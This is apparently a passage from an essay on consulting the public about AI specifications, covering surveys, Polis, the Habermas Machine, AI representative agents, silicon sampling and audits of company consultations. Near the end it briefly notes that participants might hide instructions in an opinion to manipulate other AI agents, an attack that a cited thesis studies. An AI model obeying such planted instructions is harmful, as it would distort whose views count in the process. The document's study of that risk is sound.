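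OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to accept changes to rules that users and developers cannot override. It also focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. This probably excludes much the same questions as group-aware consensus does, although asking about specific answers should at least make the resulting rules less abstract.

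Participants' written reasons matter because a ranking alone can mislead. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both answers, the assistant asks what this means. The rater prefers the longer answer because the shorter one's instruction to rephrase in English seems dismissive. A program given only the choice might instead infer that people like detail.

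Bell and colleagues use AI to turn such reasons into principles. They combine these with general values that people state before seeing any answers, because rules that a model already follows rarely come up when people rate its behaviour. In their survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, though it made little difference to how models performed on standard tests. If they are right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods may each miss something the other would catch. Their own method also has a weakness, because it chooses the general principles by how typical they are of the statements people wrote, and nobody votes on the final wording.

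### What Arrow's theorem implies

A company that collects rankings may want to combine them into one. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of doing this can meet all four of these reasonable conditions. The method must produce a consistent collective ranking from any combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. The order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may decide the result regardless of how everyone else ranks the options.

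Three voters are enough to show the difficulty. They are choosing how a chatbot should respond when someone asks whom to vote for.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Neutral comparison | Refusal | Recommendation |
| Ben | Refusal | Recommendation | Neutral comparison |
| Carla | Recommendation | Neutral comparison | Refusal |

Two of the three prefer a neutral comparison to a refusal, two prefer a refusal to a recommendation, and two prefer a recommendation to a neutral comparison. Majority voting therefore produces no winner, because whichever response the company picks, most of the voters would prefer another one.

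The theorem doesn't imply that such circles are common. Ben's ranking is unusual because he prefers both extremes to the middle option. Perhaps he thinks a comparison is just a disguised recommendation. If everyone's support falls steadily as the response moves away from their favourite, in either direction along the line from refusal to recommendation, majority voting gives a consistent result. The theorem also doesn't imply that consulting people is pointless or that every method is equally bad. If nearly everyone prefers one answer, any sensible method will choose it.

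The theorem does imply that when people's rankings conflict, the method used to combine them can decide the result. The choice of options can too, because many methods that avoid circular rankings let a third option affect the order of the other two. If a company combined rankings like those OpenAI collected by giving points for each place, the result could depend on which four answers participants saw. OpenAI instead compared the rankings with the ranker's order, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to what it did.

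Arrow's original theorem doesn't apply to Polis either, because people approve or disapprove of each statement separately instead of ranking them. A similar problem can still arise because the opinion groups depend on all the votes. Adding a few statements about one subject could move people into different groups and change the score of a statement on another subject. An organiser can reduce suspicion that they chose a convenient method by publishing the scoring rule and the cutoff before the votes come in, and by reporting which results would change under another reasonable rule.

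### Public input in the current specifications

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said Claude's constitution included a new principle about respect for disability rights, based on the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment. Anthropic replaced that constitution with a new one in January 2026.

The accounts of how Anthropic wrote the new constitution mention experts and reviewers but no public vote. Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers and list several Claude models among the authors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped the company.

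Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* also describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it hopes these "might inform" Claude's development, including the constitution. At least one discussion has already led to an experiment. Scholars had talked about mentors as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments mid-task. Claude then misbehaved less often on several internal tests, although Anthropic can't yet say how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing. These discussions can give Anthropic ideas that a survey wouldn't, but they don't show what the wider public wants.

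Anthropic has also invited outsiders to criticise the constitution. In response, *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommended that the company base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. That would partly restore the approach of Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, points out that it is unclear whether such critics will have any real authority to change the text.

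The Model Spec has a clearer link to a sample of the public, because OpenAI said the next release would include the changes it had adopted from its 2025 exercise. But OpenAI also revises the document when its staff find ambiguities, when its safety policies change and when it launches new products. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the people who ranked the answers in 2025 whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

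## Using AI systems to consult more people

OpenAI doubted that its researchers could keep reading participants' reasons if many more people took part. AI systems can do that reading. They can also interview people, draft compromises, argue on someone's behalf, and make up answers for people nobody has asked. As AI systems take over more of a participant's role, an organiser can include more people, but it becomes harder to tell whether the result is what those people think.

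### Interviewing

An AI system can conduct interviews for the organiser while participants still speak for themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of its chatbot. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

Anthropic describes three stages. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to edit. Claude then asks everyone the same questions and adapts its follow-ups to their answers. Finally, software built on Claude sorts the transcripts. In the December study, it assigned each person one main category for what they wanted from AI but could assign several for their worries. The most common hope was to do better work (19%), and the most common worry was unreliability (27%).

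The follow-up questions changed some of the results. Many people first talked about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families, which a survey with a "productivity" checkbox would have missed.

Interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes in an earlier test that Anthropic (2025) ran on 1,250 professionals when it launched the tool. If the December interviews took as long, human interviewers would have needed 13,000 to 20,000 hours to conduct them. Finishing in one 40-hour week would have required about 340 to 500 interviewers who together spoke 70 languages. Participants still had to spend the same number of hours being interviewed by the AI.

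Sorting interviews by software adds a kind of error that more interviews cannot reduce. About 3% of interviewees raised concerns about democracy and political integrity. Suppose 3% is the true figure, and the software catches four-fifths of these people but wrongly adds 2% of everyone else. It would report 4.3%, and almost half the interviews in the category wouldn't belong there. An organiser can measure these errors by having people read a few hundred random transcripts from inside the category and a few hundred from outside it.

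The larger problem is that the interviewees don't represent everyone AI affects. About 23,000 were from North America and about 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa, where roughly 15% of the world's people live. All of the interviewees used Claude. In its Public Record survey, Anthropic found that 46% of Americans who use AI at work every day worry about becoming mentally dependent on it, compared with 62% of those who never do. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. A sample of users therefore tends to understate opposition, and it excludes people affected by AI they have never used, such as a translator who lost her job to a chatbot.

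The interviewer asked about hopes before worries, which may also have made the answers more positive. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that active users had already found AI valuable.

Open questions are a poor way to count opinions. About 25% of the North American interviewees brought up jobs and the economy, whereas 64% of Americans in the Public Record, who were shown a list, said they were worried about job loss. Both figures can be right, since people don't mention everything that worries them. Interviews are better for finding out why people hold a view, and representative surveys are better for finding out how many people hold it. The same AI interviewer could also question a representative sample, including people who don't use AI.

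### Summarising and mediating

A government with 11,500 responses to a consultation could have an AI system summarise them within hours. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think this could make it easier for people to take part, but worry about errors in the summaries. They cite a test on public comments to an American government agency, in which language models subtly but significantly changed the meaning of the comments. They also cite evidence that models pick up common points better than rare ones.

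Those tests used older models, and current ones may do better. But a summary of common themes will probably leave out the one nurse who noticed that the triage tool ranks diabetics too low, and missing rare points like hers would defeat much of the purpose of an open call. An organiser should also ask the system for a list of unusual claims, each linked to the original response.

In mediation, the AI system also drafts new statements that people with different views can endorse. One example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

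1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the members see the winner or a few of the leading statements. In the trials, they ranked the leading statements themselves.
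5. The members write critiques of the statement they chose, and the system drafts and selects revised versions for another vote.

The system uses predicted votes to choose a statement, so people don't have to rank 32 similar paragraphs. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. If three statements beat one another in a circle, the one with the narrowest defeat wins.

In the British trials, published in 2024, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first versions, and groups were less divided afterwards. The results held in a sample that matched the British population. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted election contributed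 most to the statements' popularity.

The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the revised statements gave minority views too much weight. This may be because people who like a statement have little to write about it, so most of the useful suggestions come from those who don't. Participants in the trials could correct for this by choosing between the original and the revised statement in a final vote. If an organiser skips that vote to save time, participants can't make this correction.

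Tessler and several co-authors, who have reason to be hopeful about the machine because they helped build it, concede that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of its output. Anyone can inspect the voting rule, but it is hard to check why one model wrote a particular sentence or why the other predicted that Ana would dislike it. They want designers to build fairness into each part of the system and keep monitoring it.

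Lazar and Manuali doubt that someone on the losing side has reason to accept a result that nobody can reproduce. This objection is strong if the AI system makes the decision, but weaker if people vote on its drafts. They also argue that politics isn't short of proposals, and that participants may have approved the statements because the wording was vague or because little was at stake. The point about proposals seems right for abortion or taxes, but it is less convincing for chatbot behaviour, because most people have never seen a proposed rule for it.

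It is uncertain how far this helps with scale. The trials used small groups, and the claim that the machine could mediate among very large ones is so far only theoretical. Each person still has to write an opinion and a critique, which took about 15 minutes per question. Tessler and colleagues begin with the reform of US rules for allocating donated kidneys, where public consultation led to a widely praised formula but took 20 years. An AI mediator would have drafted the compromises faster, but drafting probably accounted for little of that time.

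### Choosing a few statements that represent everyone

When no single statement can satisfy everyone, an organiser would do better with a short list of the main positions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to write such a list so that it represents people in proportion to their numbers. Halpern and colleagues' method for Polis had a similar aim but could choose only from statements that participants had written.

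With n participants and k statements, any n/k people who share a view deserve a statement. The method assigns each participant to one statement, in groups of equal size. The list is unfair if at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement θ or higher but are all assigned statements they rate below θ. For example, with 100 participants and five statements, the list is unfair if 20 people would all rate the same statement 6 out of 7 but are all assigned statements they rate 5 or lower.

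In this process, a language model predicts how a given person would rate any statement and writes the statement that a group of a given size will like best. With 100 participants, it starts by writing the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who like it most are assigned to it and drop out, and the model repeats these steps with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement after five rounds.

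The proof that this is fair is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 6 or more, but each ended up with a statement they rate below 6. In the first round when any of them dropped out, all 20 were still taking part, so the model could have written the statement they all rate at 6 or more, and its 20th-highest rating would have been at least 6. The statement the model did write must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 6 too. Anyone who dropped out in that round was among the 20 who liked it most, so they rated it at least 6, which contradicts the assumption.

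Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 Americans and reduced them to five statements, then showed these to a new sample of 100. Of the new participants, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali count the other 16 as seeing a significant divergence. That seems too harsh, since 15 of them felt at least "well" represented.

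The proof assumes that the model's predictions and drafts are perfect. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), provides guarantees for approximately correct answers and for lists with a limited total length. A perfect list would show a developer which views a rule has to deal with, including some that a search for consensus would have removed. But even a perfect list wouldn't be a specification, because a chatbot can't follow five positions on abortion that contradict one another.

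### Speaking for someone

Interviewers and mediators still need people to take part each time. An AI representative interviews a person and then argues for that person's views, so it could attend many discussions after a single conversation.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in group discussions on behalf of users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion for the user, ranks proposed group statements and may add one. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one action to review. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

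Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 means identical in meaning). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the language model's own views sometimes replace the user's. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

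Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When users did correct an opinion, the group's result in that discussion was recalculated, and the agent usually updated its notes for future discussions. But the correction didn't carry over to other discussions the agent had already joined, so someone whose view had been misstated in 30 discussions would have to find and fix each misstatement.

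The largest test of AI representatives so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) recruited 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities. For the topic of AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, using less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a random topic each time.

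- In **direct discussion**, the participant argued with four AI agents, each playing an invented person.
- With an **AI representative**, an agent asked the participant three questions and then took their place in the discussion.
- With a **single AI**, a model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, using that interview and four invented ones.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire and is the highest result from their three measures of satisfaction. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

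| Measure | Representative minus single AI | Direct discussion minus single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side rating out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The rounded averages out of 10 give 53% instead of 58%. By any of these measures, people preferred having a representative to giving one interview to a single AI, and they thought being represented was about as fair as taking part themselves.

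But "direct discussion" meant one human among AI agents, so the study didn't compare representatives with a conversation between people. One participant complained that it was hard to keep up with the bots. A real citizens' panel might be more satisfying or more frustrating than any of the three processes. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to choose between a representative and a discussion with other humans, but they had experienced only the representative in the study.

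People can also be satisfied with an agent that represents them inaccurately. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but a fluent agent might persuade people of that after three questions. Their judgments of its accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between direct discussion and having a representative. Low and colleagues cite a stricter standard from earlier research, that the group should reach the same outcome as it would have with the person present. Testing this would require discussions with and without the person, and Anthis and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

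The outcome might well differ, because people change their minds when they take part. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative. An agent based on an earlier interview can't reflect changes the person would have made during the meeting.

### Whose agent gets its way

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched what each person had wanted. If someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100.

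Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write more, cooperate less or state the person's preferred numbers. Instructions to argue from logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later also did better. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 got closest to what their person wanted, and those based on Mistral Large were furthest from it.

In a parallel experiment with only Google's models, budgets from groups that included a person's agent were 6.2 points closer to that person's wishes than budgets from groups the person wasn't in. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If these effects are constant and additive, going from 5 words to 100 and from the most to the least cooperative setting would add about 6.5 points. A person with a terse, cooperative agent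 would then gain far less from being represented than someone with a talkative, uncooperative one.

These people were invented, so the results describe the agents' behaviour, not the public's. But the results do show that giving everyone one agent doesn't give everyone an equal voice. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking limits, but nobody has tested their effects yet. An organiser could also give everyone the same model and settings and vary the speaking order.

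Some participants might try to manipulate the other agents directly, for example by hiding instructions for them in an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI political representatives, studies this kind of attack. In the DeepMind study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

When agents had to write rules instead of dividing money, they agreed too easily. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group finished at the earliest point allowed, and 916 of the policies required human approval for some actions. The invented people found their favourite rule in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it in the policy of a group that had never heard from them 69% of the time. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because budgets forced the agents to disagree. A company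 that used representatives to write a constitution might get a similar text regardless of who took part.

### Replacing people with predictions

Organisers can survey simulated respondents instead of people. They tell a language model to answer a survey as, say, a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio, and repeat this with thousands of other descriptions. Researchers call this silicon sampling. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that GPT-3 could reproduce the spread of opinions in a large American election survey.

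A simulation can match the percentage of people who hold each opinion but misrepresent which opinions people hold together. Suppose half the public wants chatbots to compare candidates, and the same half wants stricter regulation of AI. If a model matches both percentages but combines the answers at random, a quarter of its simulated public will want comparisons without stricter regulation, a combination that nobody in the real public holds.

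Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by measuring how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated one. All six language models they tried on two American surveys left real people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude method that draws each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring how people's answers fit together. The crude method can't replace a survey because it needs data from one, but a model that does worse than this method is not a good substitute for people.

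The errors also vary by group. In Singapore, simulations were more accurate for people described as young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44, according to research that *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites. In an experiment with Brazilian voters, reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), models predicted political preferences better for participants who were younger, more liberal and more educated. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than real ones, so unusual opinions disappear. The order and labelling of the options can change a model's answers too, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out.

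Simulating more people doesn't correct any of this. A million simulated people would give a margin of error of ±0.1 percentage points, but that margin would measure only how consistent the model's answers are.

Predictions improve when researchers give the model much more information about a real person. Agents built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a major American social survey 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, the agent would match them on 68% of the questions. But interviewing 1,000 people for two hours each takes 2,000 hours, 12 times as long as giving them a ten-minute survey. The interviews make sense only if the organiser will have many questions to ask later, and people's opinions may have changed by then.

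Even a perfect prediction of what someone would agree to isn't consent. A surgeon who knows that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Lazar and Manuali make a similar point about democracy, which they value partly because citizens authorise the people who hold power over them and take part in public life themselves. Citizens do neither by having a model predict their votes. Lazar and Manuali add that such systems tend to treat preferences as fixed, although meeting people who disagree is one of the main ways preferences change.

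The objection is weaker for AI representatives, since a person can agree to have one, read what it wrote and dismiss it. In the Pittsburgh food charity's project, participants chose which model of their preferences represented them better. Lazar and Manuali accept that authorisation matters much less for a chatbot's conversational habits than for the coercive power of the state. A company could reasonably use simulated respondents to test the wording of a survey, or to guess which groups might object to a new tone of voice. It shouldn't use a model's prediction to claim that the public supports a rule.

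### The costs that remain

| Tool | Cost it removes | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer | Paying interviewers and translators, and most of the reading | Finding participants, their time, and checking how the software sorted their answers |
| AI mediator | Most of the drafting | Finding participants, and their time to write, criticise and vote |
| AI representative | Most of a person's time after the interview | The interview, checking what the agent said, and keeping agents' influence equal |
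| Simulated respondents | Finding participants, and all of their time | Surveying real people to check the predictions, and getting anyone's consent |

Agents that represent people could save the most time for those whom many organisations want to consult. If 20 organisations each ask a resident for eight hours a year, the total is 160 hours. With an agent, the resident could spend ten minutes being interviewed and ten minutes checking the agent's work for each organisation, or under seven hours in total. Judging by Habermolt's users, most people would probably skip the checking, so the organiser should pay a random sample to do it. A sample of about 400 people would be enough to estimate the share of misrepresented participants to within five percentage points, however many agents took part.

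A chatbot company has a further reason to be careful with AI representatives. If it consulted the public about whether its chatbot may recommend a candidate, its own model could be speaking for people who might want to restrict its product. The company could instead use AI interviewers to question a representative sample in each country and an AI mediator to draft possible rules, and have an independent organisation check the transcripts. The participants should then vote on the drafts themselves.

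## Checking influence and revising the result

Even if participants vote on the drafts, the chatbot may not follow the rule they chose. The company can reword the rule, shelve it or fail to train the model to follow it, and people who answered a survey months earlier will probably never know. An outsider can ask five questions to find out whether the participants had any influence.

- What was open to change when the company invited people? If it had already decided to launch a feature, participants could influence only the details.
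- Who made the final decision? "We listened to the public" leaves it unclear who could have said no.
- What did the company refuse, and why? Participants can argue with a reason, but not with silence.
- Did participants see the final text? Staff who merge and reword statements can change the meaning without intending to.
- Did the model's behaviour change?

A company's own figures can make participants' influence look greater than it was. Suppose a company has planned 100 rules and participants agree with 80 of them. If it revises 5 of the other 20 to match their views, it can say it followed the public on 85% of the rules, although the consultation changed only 5. An outsider can tell how many rules changed only if the company recorded its plans before it saw the answers. It should publish those plans, or at least leave a dated copy with someone independent.

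Outsiders can check the model's behaviour by giving it the same prompts before and after the consultation. With 400 conversations each time, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points. But a new model differs from the old one in many ways, so the testers should also measure a behaviour that nobody was consulted about. If that changed just as much, the consultation probably wasn't the cause.

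### Auditing Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta's October 2023 forum, a deliberative poll, is a good test of these questions because so much about it is public.

Participants could influence principles for how chatbots treat their users. Meta chose the topic, participants rated proposals that other people had written, and Meta made the final decision. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, say that Meta's forums only inform the company's policies and products.

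It is much harder to find out what Meta refused. Before the results came out, a company spokesperson told Democracy Technologies that Meta's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how best to use this kind of input. Participants had therefore given up a weekend before Meta knew how it would use their answers. Broxmeyer (2024) announced the results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* with three takeaways: Meta had held the forum with two partners, it was publishing the results so that others could use them, and it would hold another forum in more countries. None of these is a change to a chatbot, so readers can't tell from the takeaways alone whether Meta had rejected a finding or just hadn't acted on it yet.

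A deliberative poll produces percentages, so there was no final text to show participants. Someone at Meta still had to turn the percentages into rules, and participants would most need to check that step.

Outsiders could answer the last question. Most American participants ended up opposed to letting a chatbot use past conversations without informing the user. A tester could mention a nut allergy to Meta's chatbot one day, ask for a cake recipe the next, and see whether the chatbot discloses that it is using the earlier conversation. If it does, the forum may be the reason, but a privacy law or a competitor's product may also explain it.

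Meta deserves credit for publishing partly unwelcome results. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment does better on the last question, because a disability rights principle based on it later entered Claude's constitution. This is only one principle, but an outsider can trace it to the experiment. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals from its 2025 exercise internally, but the company at least gave general reasons for those it rejected.

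### What participants are usually allowed to change

Most projects would do no better than Meta's forum on the first question. In all 80 published projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, participants helped shape the user interface, such as how a system explains its results. In only 8 projects could they influence the model itself, for example which factors it used or how high a score had to be to trigger a decision. In 8, they helped set the system's scope and purpose. A patient in a typical project could comment on the triage tool's screen, but not on how heavily the tool weighs chest pain.

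Participants rarely had a chance to see what became of their advice. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only 18 projects worked with the same people more than once, and 3 kept members of the community involved throughout.

None of the projects let participants rule out AI altogether. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues collected papers about designing AI systems. If patients had talked a hospital out of buying a triage tool, there would have been no AI project to write about. The review also relies on what researchers chose to report, and researchers who call their method participatory are unlikely to understate what participants did.

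Many of the 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had wanted to give participants more power. In companies, they had to fit their projects to senior managers' targets, and one was "a little jaded" about whether firms would ever change course. Another defended two-hour sessions as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree with that as a general rule, because they think participation can be worse than none if it exploits people, strengthens those who already have power or takes the place of something better.

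Influence is even harder to check when other people stand in for those affected or relay their views. One health project used actors to play patients, but an actor can't say whether the finished system suits a patient. An interviewee from industry recruited colleagues who shared a background with the intended users. In other projects, specialists in user research met the participants and passed on what they had learned, so one AI researcher "hardly got to talk to them at all". Specialists can change the meaning of what participants said, and participants who never meet the engineers can't correct it.

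The evidence from inside companies is thinner and more discouraging. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them in commercial AI labs. They concluded that the labs' scattered efforts gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. The method interviewees mentioned most was consulting outsiders, usually experts rather than members of the public. One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

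The labs also had little reason to publish what they did. Some interviewees worried about bad publicity, and one thought that describing the company's methods might give away something valuable. An outsider asking the five questions would therefore have found few documents.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of the people who accepted already had an interest in participation. Even they could describe few projects, so their colleagues had probably seen fewer. But the interviews took place before Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI ran their best-known consultations on AI, so they can't show whether companies have improved. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines more recent projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, from each one's purpose and remit to its outcome. Outsiders should also compare a project's purpose and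 remit with its outcome, because a project can fulfil a modest remit and still change nothing.

### Participation-washing and honest advice

Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up participation-washing themselves. Mona Sloane and colleagues, who are usually cited for this criticism, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. As Groves and colleagues summarise it, Sloane and colleagues object to projects that promise to centre marginalised communities but in practice use their labour, often without recognising it as labour. The project team looks fair and gets useful data, while the community gets very little. One of the interviewees described the crudest version, in which a company talks to "some Black people", hears that a product is fine and congratulates itself on being responsible.

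In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) partly defend consultations that bind nobody. They argue that a process can be legitimate even if the organiser has no duty to act on what people say. It serves a different purpose from a process that gives people authority, and organisers should make clear which they are offering. A hospital could tell patients that its medical director will treat their answers as advice, make the decision herself and publish her reasons by a certain date. Patients could then decide whether to spend ten minutes on the survey.

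I think this reply answers the charge of deception. A nurse's advice can improve a triage tool even if she has no vote, and she has no reason to feel cheated if nobody promised her one. But a label doesn't get people paid for their work. It also doesn't help if a manager sends the researchers back for a different answer, because then even the advice isn't what participants said. Organisers can prevent that by having someone independent publish the results before the company responds.

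Another worry is that consultations will make laws seem unnecessary. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* quotes OpenAI as saying it regards its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. Outsiders can check this too, by seeing whether a company cites its consultations when it argues against a proposed law.

### Democracy levels

Ovadya and colleagues offer a finer scale than "advice" and "authority", modelled on the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. At each level, one more task moves from a company, or any other authority that can act alone, to a democratic process. The last column of the table applies their definitions to a chatbot's rule on recommending candidates.

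| Level | What the democratic process does | How the rule comes about |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes it |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rule, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the panel's rule unless it is illegal or technically impossible |
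| L4 | Starts automatically | A new panel with binding powers meets before every national election, whether or not the company wants one |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Meta's forums are at L1. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI between L0 and L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements, and L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result. Checking becomes much easier for outsiders at L2, because the company can't ignore a proposal without using a procedure that people can see.

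The levels measure power. Separate questions about the quality of the process cover how representative, informed and resistant to manipulation it is, whether the company can legally and technically bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. A panel that represents the public well may have no power. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at L4, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

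A higher level is therefore not always better. If a panel is badly informed, binding a company to the panel's decision makes a mistake harder to correct. A company can reduce that risk by using different levels for different questions, or by making a decision binding for only two years.

A company's reasons for going beyond L1 are less clear. Ovadya and colleagues argue that handing over some important decisions harms a company much less than complying with new regulation, being broken up or losing public trust. That holds only if somebody punishes companies that refuse. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that five years of bad headlines about technology firms "didn't affect share price, or revenue". Without pressure from legislators or customers, most companies will probably stay at L1.

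### Keeping disagreement in the text

A rule can lose the public support it had when people voted on it. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who found that many participants' priorities had changed a great deal by the end of a single project, and who compared modelling them to hitting a moving target. A specification therefore needs a way to be revised, and whoever revises it needs to know which parts people originally disagreed about.

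Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping this record in a "living constitution" for a publicly backed national model, with Denmark as their example. Citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a joint committee of developers and citizens decides on them, marking each in one of three ways.

A provision is **settled** if nobody materially objects to it after discussion. Beltoft and colleagues expect most of the text to be settled, including protections for human rights and the model's absolute prohibitions.

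For a **contested** provision, the constitution contains a main version and at least one minority version, with a note of who supports each and why. The committee grants contested status only if the person requesting it shows that the disagreement has persisted through informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group rather than from individuals, and concerns values rather than facts.

An **underdetermined** provision deliberately leaves a question open, such as how to handle conflicts between countries' privacy laws, so that people can settle it once they know where the model will operate.

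The chatbot's rule on elections would probably be contested. The main version might have the chatbot compare the candidates without recommending one, and a minority version might let it name the closest match if the user asks. Group-aware consensus would have removed the subject from the document. Here both versions remain, and the committee reconsiders them at each scheduled review. If opinion has changed, the committee can promote the minority version without starting again. It can also see from the record whether the same group loses every time, which would suggest a problem with the process.

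Courts similarly publish dissenting opinions, which later judges sometimes adopt. Beltoft and colleagues want the committee to draft the minority versions as well as the main ones, because otherwise the losing side's text might be worse written and easier to dismiss.

The model still has to respond when a user asks whom to vote for. Beltoft and colleagues leave the choice of response to the people who train and deploy it. The model could present both positions, follow the main version unless a particular deployment calls for the other, or pass the question to a human. Beltoft and colleagues say the minority text has the same standing as the main text, but if the model follows the main version by default, most users will never see the other. In that case, the minority has its position recorded and a better chance next time, which is worthwhile but isn't equal treatment.

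Requiring a disagreement to belong to a group could also exclude some people. Patients with a rare speech impairment may have a serious objection to the triage tool's voice system but no association to raise it for them. The committee would have to look for such people, since they may not know that anyone else shares their objection.

Beltoft and colleagues also want every provision to have a source that readers can examine. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude relied on outside sources, and they criticise the current version for relying on the company's own arguments instead, even calling it illegitimate. That seems too harsh, because outsiders can also challenge an argument, and few specifications of any kind could pass the test Beltoft and colleagues use, which is whether everyone affected could agree to a norm after free discussion.

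### A simulation with hostile citizens

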